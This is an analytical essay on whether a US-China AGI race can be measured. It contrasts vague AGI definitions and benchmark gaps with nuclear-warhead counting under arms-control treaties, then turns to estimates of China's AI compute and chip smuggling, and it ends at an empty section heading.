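# Whether an AGI race can be measured: judging relative AI capability compared with counting nuclear warheads

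## What would it mean for one country to be ahead in AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. There is no agreed test for it, but governments and companies speak of a race to build it, above all between the United States and China. In July 2025 President Trump said that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. The language recalls the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union tracked each other's stocks of nuclear weapons. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, examines how such a race might affect relations between states. In her chapter, the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that AI has no visible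 indicator like a missile count, because the progress that matters is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters that outsiders cannot easily inspect. Judging whether anything could replace the missile count requires first knowing what it would measure.

### The missing finish line

The contest over AI has no goal as clear as building an atomic bomb before Hitler or putting a man on the moon, according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*, a report on Trump's speech. Part of the trouble is that AGI has been defined in different ways. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, once defined it as an automated system that does all economically valuable work as well as humans or better, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026)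 gives the company's definition as systems generally smarter than humans. A program could meet the second definition but not the first if it were smarter than nearly everyone but couldn't do physical work such as mending a pipe.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures AI systems against a well-educated adult, using adapted human tests. It covers ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, based on a leading psychological model of human abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness. This is about as concrete as definitions of AGI get, but the total depends on choices that others could make differently, such as how much weight to give each domain. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in upbringing, schooling, culture and available tools,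 and there is no standard set of tasks, no accepted way to combine abilities into one score and no fixed budget of resources for the comparison.

More evidence about what the models can do will not necessarily settle which country is ahead in AGI, because the same system can pass one test for AGI and fail another. In 2023, researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides of the dispute that followed largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

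The companies competing to build AGI also write many of its definitions, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) warns that each company's definition tends to include the features of its own best model. Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI, citing coding skills comparable to those of Anthropic's top engineers. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing for a new model, GPT-6 Astra, by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". The term once had contractual consequences in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Siegler (2026) remarks in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*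 that even those two companies never agreed on what it meant.

If the first to reach AGI wins the race, then on Brockman's view an American company had just won. Twelve days later, the Associated Press article *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) described a race still under way.

Forecasts also use the term "AGI" loosely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from disagreement about what it is. The RAND and Perry World House volume is a good example, because its editors let each contributor choose a definition.

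| Contributor to Kreps and colleagues | What the contributor has in mind | Expected arrival, as of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | Computers do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people (he avoids relying on the term AGI) | By the end of 2027 |
| Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe | Highly autonomous AI that equals or surpasses people at most economically valuable work | Early to mid-2030s |
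| Karl Mueller | AI that does a broad range of complex tasks better or more efficiently than people and can improve itself | Not before the 2030s |
| Sarah Kreps | Autonomous reasoning, learning and planning across many domains | In 15 to 30 years |
| James Fearon | Anything from current frontier models to superintelligence | No date; current models already count |

On Fearon's deliberately broad usage both countries have AGI now. On Kreps's, neither may have it before 2040.

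### How a frontier model is made, and by whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and making one starts with chips. American firms such as Nvidia, working with manufacturers and toolmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, supply most of the advanced processors (GPUs). A developer installs thousands of them in a data centre and gathers enormous amounts of text and other data. In the first stage, pretraining, a neural network repeatedly predicts missing or upcoming pieces of that data and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors, and so learns language and general knowledge. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in Kreps and colleagues that this trial-and-error stage could carry models well past human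 ability wherever some source of feedback exists. OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, its largest run to date, and earlier models played a significant part in supervising the training.

As of December 2026, the main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Chan and Castillo name Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) and Alibaba as the Chinese ones. These are all companies, so "China is ahead" or "America is ahead" is usually shorthand for a claim about the best firm in each country. It could also be a claim about depth, meaning how many firms each country has near the front. A country with one brilliant laboratory might rank lower on depth than one with four good ones.

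### Five things "ahead" can mean

Most public comparisons concern the best released model. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June 2026, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, was reporting a gap of around 3%. Comparing released models has the great advantage that anyone can check them. But a percentage of a test score is an odd unit for national standing, and scores depend on the test conditions. Forlini reports that Astra scored 66% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, with the standard set of supporting tools and 99.9% with a better one.

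The best unreleased model may be more capable than the best released one. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), an August 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses an internal Anthropic model that scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for the company's Mythos 5.

Others mean that a country leads in inputs: chips, electricity, data, money and skilled people. This is a claim about what the country will be able to do next, and it is only loosely linked to present performance. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts observed that American laboratories use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese firms use fewer resources and may give up some performance as a result. Inputs still matter even if a rival steals or copies the leader's model. Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on states that acquire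 a model this way, since they still need chips to adapt it and run it at scale.

A country can also be ahead in its rate of progress. When the gap shrank from 9% to 6%, Chinese models were improving faster on that measure but were still behind. Rates measured over short periods are unreliable. At three points a month, the gap would have closed by August, but China Daily still found a gap of about 3% in October, though the two series may not be comparable. A single release can produce most of a month's change, and the release that mattered in June was Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

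Finally, a country can be ahead in using AI, in its economy or its armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe, who study arms control, stress in Kreps and colleagues that states are competing over how well they can integrate AI into the weapons they already have. Fearon, a political scientist, adds that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions before it becomes a military capability. He suspects that the country that best reorganises its defence industry will see the largest military effects, which is more a political problem than a computer science one. Azerbaijan's early adoption and skilful use of drones, for example, helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

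In practice, different countries can be ahead in different senses. The journalist Jan Krikke, writing in Asia Times, gives the United States the edge in frontier models and private investment, and gives China the lead in installing industrial robots and in AI publications and patents. An American official judging by models and a Chinese official judging by industrial robots could therefore both be right that their own country is ahead.

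### Whether there is a race at all

Krikke thinks the split is a reason to drop the race metaphor. He compares AI with electricity, which nobody owned and which enriched the countries that used it widely. He thinks the greater danger for America is building the world's best models and then failing to use them. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre take a milder view and count five separate races between the two countries. Axios was harsher than either, calling the race largely a convenient fiction for raising money.

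Sam Roggeveen writes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that people who speak of an AI race often assume it has a finish line and that the winner gains lasting power over the loser. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, meaning a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. Roggeveen quotes the China analyst Dan Wang on two ways it might happen. A superintelligent system might cripple an adversary's military command by cyberattack. Or it might keep improving itself until it passed some threshold, then advance so far within weeks or even hours that its owner's scientific lead became insurmountable.

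Wang doubts that an American lead would last. He argues that Chinese laboratories are not years behind, so they would probably follow an American breakthrough closely, and that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. Roggeveen argues that the Second World War would surely have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. It is much less clear that coming second, third or fourth made such a difference in the Cold War. In Roggeveen's view, whether AI is a race therefore depends on whether it will matter more than nuclear weapons and whether the United States and China are already in an existential struggle.

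Several chapters of Kreps and colleagues present the case for taking the ranking seriously, though not all the contributors accept it. Fearon quotes its strongest form from a February 2025 RAND paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, which lists among the security problems of AGI a large first-mover advantage from the sudden appearance of "decisive wonder weapons". Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, lists what advocates of this view expect the winner to gain: attacks no other state could stop, defences that hold even against a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and the means to manipulate a rival's politics. The argument relies mainly on self-improvement. If AGI can build better AGI, a small lead at the right moment grows, and the leader might end up with sole control of the technology. Brundage also sees benefits in being first and thinks the strategic situation could change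 within weeks or months, though he does not claim that anyone would gain a monopoly.

Fearon objects that North Korea, with about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. To overcome that protection, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to succeed across thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse, and an enemy could get around even a perfect missile shield by smuggling its bombs in. Fearon therefore sees little reason to panic if China gets AGI first, although he grants that AGI might help a state seize marginal territory. Vaynman and Volpe come to a similar conclusion for a different reason. They expect the major powers to reach the important milestones at about the same time, and any leader to be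 unsure how large or durable its lead is. Mueller allows that Beijing might even prefer to come second, letting the Americans do the expensive early work and then putting the results to better use.

Much of this disagreement depends on how long the leader stays ahead and how long it needs to convert better AI into an advantage that the follower cannot undo. Arriving first is decisive only if the conversion takes less time than the lead lasts. Axios reported in 2025 that most experts put the American lead between a few months and a couple of years. If conversion takes many years, as Fearon's point about factories and production processes suggests, the follower will have comparable models long before it is complete, and it would be more useful to compare how each country uses them. If conversion takes hours, a lead of one week would be enough, and an error of a month in estimating the gap could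 mean picking the wrong winner.

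## How are nuclear warheads counted, and why is AI capability different?

The United States and the Soviet Union also wanted to know who was ahead, and from 1972 they could argue from agreed numbers. The count starts with missile silos, submarines and heavy bombers rather than individual warheads, which are far easier to hide and were never all counted. A warhead fits in a lorry, and a bunker full of warheads looks much like an empty one from above.

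### From a photograph to a total

Each side first uses its own satellites, radars and other sensors, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. Satellites photograph silo fields, submarine ports and airfields, and radar follows missile tests, all without the other country's help. The United States had no such pictures for most of the 1950s, when it feared a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist.

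According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the Soviets rejected inspections because they feared espionage, so SALT I, the first pair of American-Soviet limits, relied on national technical means alone. Later agreements made observation easier by barring the parties from jamming each other's satellites or hanging nets over mobile missiles, and sometimes by requiring them to open the roofs of buildings so that the missiles inside were visible from space.

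A picture of a silo doesn't show how many warheads its missile carries. By the 1970s a single missile could carry several, each aimed at a different target. Negotiators dealt with this through counting rules, which assign a number of warheads to a visible object. SALT I limited launchers instead of warheads, so a silo for a one-warhead missile counted the same as a silo for a missile with several. SALT II, which the US never ratified, counted every missile of a type as a multiple-warhead missile if that type had ever been tested with more than one. START I, signed in 1991, assigned each missile type a fixed number of warheads. If that number was ten, every deployed missile of that type counted as ten warheads, even if it carried only six.

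New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, dropped this rule for missiles and counted the warheads actually on board. It still counted bombers by convention, each as one warhead, however many it could carry.

| | SALT I (1972) | START I (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on a missile | No count; the limits applied to launchers | A fixed number for each missile type | The number on board |
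| Warheads on a bomber | No limit on bombers | One, or a larger fixed number for bombers with long-range cruise missiles | One |
| Means of checking | National technical means | National technical means, data exchanges and many types of inspection | National technical means, data exchanges and two types of inspection |

Under START I and New START, each country also told the other where its missiles and bombers were, and notified it when it destroyed one. A state could lie in these reports, but Baker points out that a detailed lie is easier to expose. An inspector would need to know about most of Russia's bases to prove a national total of missiles false, but a visit to one base could be enough if Russia had declared a number for each.

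The inspections were simple. Inspectors arrived at short notice, travelled with an escort from the host country, and mostly looked, counted and measured, sometimes with a tape measure. They could visit only a small sample, but that is often enough to reveal large-scale cheating. Suppose a country has understated the warheads on a fifth of its missiles and inspectors examine one missile at random on each visit. Each visit has a 20% chance of finding a false declaration, so the chance of finding at least one in ten visits is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. A country that had falsified only one missile in a hundred would probably avoid detection, but it would have gained little.

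Earlier treaties had also allowed monitoring at three missile assembly plants, where about 30 monitors lived beside the other side's factory and checked every outgoing load big enough to contain a banned missile. New START's negotiators left out this monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

Baker finds no known major failure in the verification of START I, New START or the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. This is good evidence, but it covers only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and undetected violations would not appear in the record. Inspectors also went only to sites that the host country had declared, so countries relied on satellites and spies to find secret bases.

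### New START and its expiry

New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not. The limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly fill. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, on 540 delivery systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*.

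The bomber rule made that figure lower than the number of weapons at hand. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a table that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) updates regularly, now puts deployed strategic warheads at 1,796 for Russia and 1,670 for the United States. Neither figure implies a violation, because the table includes the weapons stored at bomber bases.

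The checks on warhead numbers stopped years before the limits lapsed. The Republic, an American newspaper, reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, and both countries stopped exchanging data. American officials then had to rely on their own sources, and concluded that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* presents this as a sign of how capable national technical means can be. Detecting a possible excess of a few warheads in 1,550 from a distance is impressive, but the officials were still uncertain, and inspections could have helped to remove that uncertainty.

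The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one five-year extension, which the two presidents used in 2021. It therefore expired on 5 February 2026, ending a system of 18 on-site inspections a year and twice-yearly data exchanges, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses* (2026). Russia had offered to respect the numerical limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

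American officials want the next treaty to include China. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" in 2026, RFE/RL reported. China says that its forces are nowhere near the American or Russian level and that it won't join disarmament talks for now. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

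The United States and Russia can now put stored warheads back on missiles they already have. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could raise the number of warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to as many as 800, and could realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. Both deployed arsenals could nearly double if every missile and bomber were fully loaded, although the organisation thinks this highly unlikely. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START negotiations, warned senators that Russia could outpace the United States in adding warheads. Adding warheads to existing missiles requires no new silos, so much of the increase would be hard to see from space.

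### The warheads outside the count

The treaties did not limit most warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has 4,400 usable warheads, of which 2,604 are in reserve, including all 1,794 of its shorter-range "non-strategic" weapons. The United States keeps 1,930 of about 3,700 in reserve. So more than half of each stockpile was outside New START's main limit even when the treaty was working as intended. Each country also has over a thousand retired warheads waiting to be dismantled.

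Negotiators had practical reasons for leaving stored warheads out. If two countries agreed to limit every warhead they owned, an inspector would have to decide whether a sealed container held a real weapon. Radiation readings could show this, since plutonium and uranium give off recognisable gamma rays and neutrons. But readings detailed enough to rule out a decoy would also reveal how much nuclear material the weapon contains and how its designers arranged it, which the owner wants to keep secret. One proposed solution puts a computer between the detector and the inspector, so that the inspector sees only a green or red light. The owner then has to trust that the computer isn't leaking the readings, and the inspector has to trust that nobody has rigged the light. No arms-control treaty has yet used such a device to count warheads.

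Inspectors have used radiation to tell two known missile types apart, which is easier than proving that an unknown object is a warhead. Under the 1987 intermediate-range missile treaty, they had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how they did this with equipment that measured neutrons.

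### How well outsiders can count today

The FAS and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) dominate the public estimates. Their counts usually agree, but this is weak confirmation because the same two analysts lead both. Kristensen and Korda (2026) say in *World nuclear forces*, SIPRI's yearbook chapter, that their tables summarise their own work for the FAS and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Comparisons with figures from governments and other researchers are more useful.

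Two estimates of Russia's usable nuclear stockpile differ by less than 5%. Kristensen and Korda put it at about 4,400 warheads, and the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that it was about 4,600. Decades of treaty declarations helped make the estimate this good, but those declarations have now stopped. The number of non-strategic weapons, which no treaty covered, is less certain, and American intelligence gave a range of 1,000 to 2,000 in 2022.

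The current figures for China also look close. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 620 warheads. The Pentagon's December 2025 report said the total had stayed in the "low 600s" through 2024 and would pass 1,000 by 2030, according to *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (Breaking Defense, 2025). These two figures are not independent either. China has never published the size of its arsenal, so analysts use satellite images, parade videos and official statements to estimate how many warheads each kind of launcher has. Kristensen and colleagues could reach the Pentagon's figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to newly built silos. Up to about a quarter of the Chinese total therefore rests on an assumption about weapons for missiles that China is still fielding.

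American forecasts of China's warhead count have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020. In 2020 the Pentagon put the actual number in the low 200s. More recent forecasts have been too low, and in 2025 the head of Strategic Command told senators that China had outpaced every previous American estimate.

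Analysts also disagree about whether the Pentagon now overestimates or underestimates China's arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues warn that official American statements can reflect worst-case thinking. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon's count is too low, because a slowdown in warhead production makes no sense while China is loading more than 100 silos. This is a fair point about the report's consistency, though stored warheads could explain it. Schneider also cites a projection by the analyst Richard Fisher that China will have 6,328 to 8,260 warheads by 2035. This is much harder to believe, because it would require a very large increase in production. The largest estimate of China's nuclear material in Schneider's article, from 2019, would be enough for 3,878 warheads.

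Outsiders have to estimate North Korea's warhead count almost entirely from its stock of raw material, which is itself uncertain. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* puts the country's highly enriched uranium at 300 to 1,700 kilograms. *Fissile Material and Nuclear Force Structure in North Korea*, from the British defence institute RUSI, calculates that the country could have made 72 to 188 warheads by the end of 2023, including 21 to 23 thermonuclear warheads and 51 to 165 simpler ones.

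| Who gave the figure | North Korean warheads | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 2026 | "A few dozen" | Existing arsenal |
| President Trump, August 2026 | 57 | Existing arsenal |
| Kristensen and colleagues, 2026 | About 60 | Assembled warheads; material for at least 90 |
| South Korea's defence minister, August 2026 | 80 to 120 | Existing arsenal |
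| Lee Sang-kyu, South Korean defence researcher, November 2025 | 127 to 150 | Likely arsenal, judged from production of nuclear material |
| RUSI, end of 2023 | 72 to 188 | Warheads the material could have supplied |

The South Korean minister's figure exceeded Trump's by 23 to 63 warheads, a large difference between allies watching the same country. The minister later said his figure came from a private research institute, according to Prokerala's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). Estimates differ partly because a country may not have turned all its nuclear material into weapons. Still, a warhead count made without declarations or inspectors can be wrong by a factor of two or three.

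### Four tests

Nuclear arsenals can be counted in warheads. Russia has 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, 4,400 usable ones, and 5,420 including those awaiting dismantlement. These totals differ only in which warheads they include, and two governments can write down which total they mean. AI capability has no comparable unit. If one model scores 60% on a benchmark and another scores 30%, the first isn't twice as capable, and a different benchmark might reverse their order.

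AI has countable inputs, such as chips and the arithmetic operations they perform. Estimating AI capability from these is like estimating North Korea's arsenal from its uranium. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that one weapon requires 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, though Baker reports that critics think a skilled designer could manage with between an eighth and a half of the agency's standard amounts. That margin is wide even though the technology is 80 years old. AI developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same chips, so the conversion rate from chips to capability changes while people are trying to estimate it.

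A large data centre is at least as visible to outsiders as a missile silo, but the model inside it is not. A trained model is a set of files, which its owner can copy, move or delete without changing anything visible from a satellite. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that nothing comparable exists for AI. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Warheads in storage are also invisible, though, and missiles were visible partly because of negotiated rules, such as opening the roofs over them, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. Baker thinks inspectors could one day verify AI training in a similar way, through mechanisms built into advanced chips. These would show how a country used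 its chips but not, by themselves, how capable the resulting models were.

Nuclear forces also change slowly enough for a count to stay useful. China's arsenal, which Kristensen and colleagues describe as the fastest-growing in the world, grew from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025, by Kristensen and Korda's estimates. Refilling 50 empty American silos would probably take several years, and adding warheads across the submarine fleet would take many months, though crews could load bombers within days or weeks. A data exchange every six months was adequate for forces like these. In AI, by contrast, the Bloomberg Intelligence gap between American and Chinese models shrank by a third in one month. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, write that AI may advance considerably while diplomats are still negotiating. Even a careful treaty definition of today's leading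 models could be out of date before anyone signed the treaty.

A country's warhead total predicts, up to a point, what the country can do. Physicists know what a nuclear explosion of a given size does to a city, so the number of warheads limits how many cities the country could destroy. A benchmark score has no comparable link to economic or military power, which depends heavily on how a country uses its models.

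### Did warhead totals measure advantage?

A serious objection to drawing the contrast this sharply is that warhead totals were never a good measure of nuclear advantage. When someone reminded US officials that even 1,500 Chinese warheads would be less than half the American stockpile, Lieutenant General Thomas Bussiere, then deputy head of Strategic Command, answered that the comparison was "not just a stockpile number" and that the readiness and posture of the forces mattered too.

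China's rank depends heavily on what is counted. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. It ranks a distant third in usable warheads and fifth in deployed warheads, with perhaps 34 deployed, compared with 280 for France and 120 for Britain. Its deployed count is low because it keeps nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles.

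Accuracy can matter more than numbers when the target is a hardened silo. A standard approximation for the chance that one warhead destroys its target is

$$P = 1 - 0.5^{(R/C)^2}$$

where R is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo, and C is the distance from the aim point within which half of all warheads land. If both are 200 metres, the chance is 50%. If engineers halve C to 100 metres, it rises to 94%. A hundred such warheads aimed at a hundred silos would now destroy about 94 of them instead of 50, and the official count would still be 100. A bigger bomb could achieve the same result, but because R grows roughly with the cube root of explosive power, it would have to be eight times as powerful.

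Survivability can reverse a ranking by warhead count. A country with 1,000 warheads at a few known bases might have only 50 left after a surprise attack. A rival with 300, half of them on submarines at sea, could still have 150. The rival has fewer warheads but is in a better position to retaliate, and the fear of retaliation deters attacks.

The objection is right about advantage, and it makes warheads and AI look more alike in what a number can predict. But AI capability still has no unit, or a way to check one. The 1,550-warhead limit was useful to both governments, even though it revealed little about who would win a war, because each could define it, watch the other's forces and notice a large breach.

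Nuclear counts can also be wrong by a lot without changing the main conclusion. Fearon's point about North Korea's security holds about as well with 60 warheads as with 150. If a small lead in AGI could be decisive, even a small error in measuring relative capability could change the conclusion.

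## Can a rival's computing power be counted?

Computing power, or compute, is the input to an AI model that is most like a warhead. It comes from chips, which are physical objects. Only a few firms design the advanced ones, and the data centres that hold them are visible in satellite images. Neither superpower sent its warheads through a third country's customs, but according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan, where factories join each processor to its memory.

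Chips differ widely in computing power, so analysts convert them into H100 equivalents (H100e) rather than simply counting them. They divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American export controls, counts as 0.15.

The unit suits training better than everyday use. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes that the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at answering users' queries because of its high memory bandwidth. The choice of unit also affects measured growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the arithmetic capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold over one recent year, while their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

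### From chip sales to national totals

Epoch AI, a research organisation whose data most public estimates use, starts with chip production, using financial reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates to estimate how many chips each designer has sold. In January 2026 it put the world's stock at over 15 million H100e, drawing more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. It later estimated that the total was about 20 million at the end of 2025.

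Bookkeeping errors can change these totals. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100e, or 5% of the world total, from its ownership data because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from a category for other owners. The totals also go out of date quickly, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's TPU chips alone totaled 2 million H100e.

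The next step is to find out where the chips went. Epoch's analysts use customs records and add the chips that China makes itself. They estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share of new compute reportedly rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

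ChinaTalk's estimate adds up every route by which Chinese companies get compute, including renting it abroad:

| Source of China's compute | Estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

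The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute, and it is unclear how closely its chips match their advertised performance. China's total is about 14% of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 9% to 24%.

A second ChinaTalk estimate was based instead on how much compute China's AI companies would need to train their models and serve their users, and it also came to roughly 2.8 million. The analysts worked independently and compared notes only afterwards, so the match is encouraging, but estimates this uncertain can easily agree by luck. ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude.

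A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article cites a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, about the rate at which an H100 performs 16-bit operations, so that implies about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. If the official meant 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast, the total would be about 0.8 million.

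*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Chinese companies' share even lower, at just over 5% as of the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei.

### Estimating what smugglers hide

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted the equivalent of about 282,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025. Half of that comes from a single case involving employees of the server maker Supermicro. The analysts then lower the total to account for chips that may never have reached China, and raise it to account for undetected smuggling.

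The result is so uncertain because nobody knows what share of smuggling investigators detect. The analysts chose 25% as their central value, drawing on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. As a simplified calculation, suppose half of the alleged chips, or 141,000 H100e, arrived. If investigators detect 25% of all smuggling, the true total would be 141,000 ÷ 0.25, or 564,000. If they detect only 10%, it would be 1.4 million, and if they detect 80%, it would be 176,000. Epoch's full simulation gives similar results, with a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

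Epoch's second method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, which gives about 700,000. Combining the two methods gives a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the true figure is at the top of that range, most of the AI compute in China at the end of 2025 had been smuggled in.

Trade statistics provide some independent evidence. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Electricity requirements can also show that a claimed location for servers is unlikely. In the Supermicro case, a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and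 export controls?*, points out that these servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

Even visiting the buildings may not show how many chips a company has. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them by November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company, it found about 86,000. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it had found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

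Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give the newest estimate in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100e, the figure implied by the Bangkok shipment, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 2 million H100e. This is more than the top of Epoch's range, though it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

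About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting for Beijing to allow large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). An H200 has about the same arithmetic power as an H100. Approval from Beijing could therefore add nearly as much compute to the mainland as Epoch's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

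### Finding the data centres

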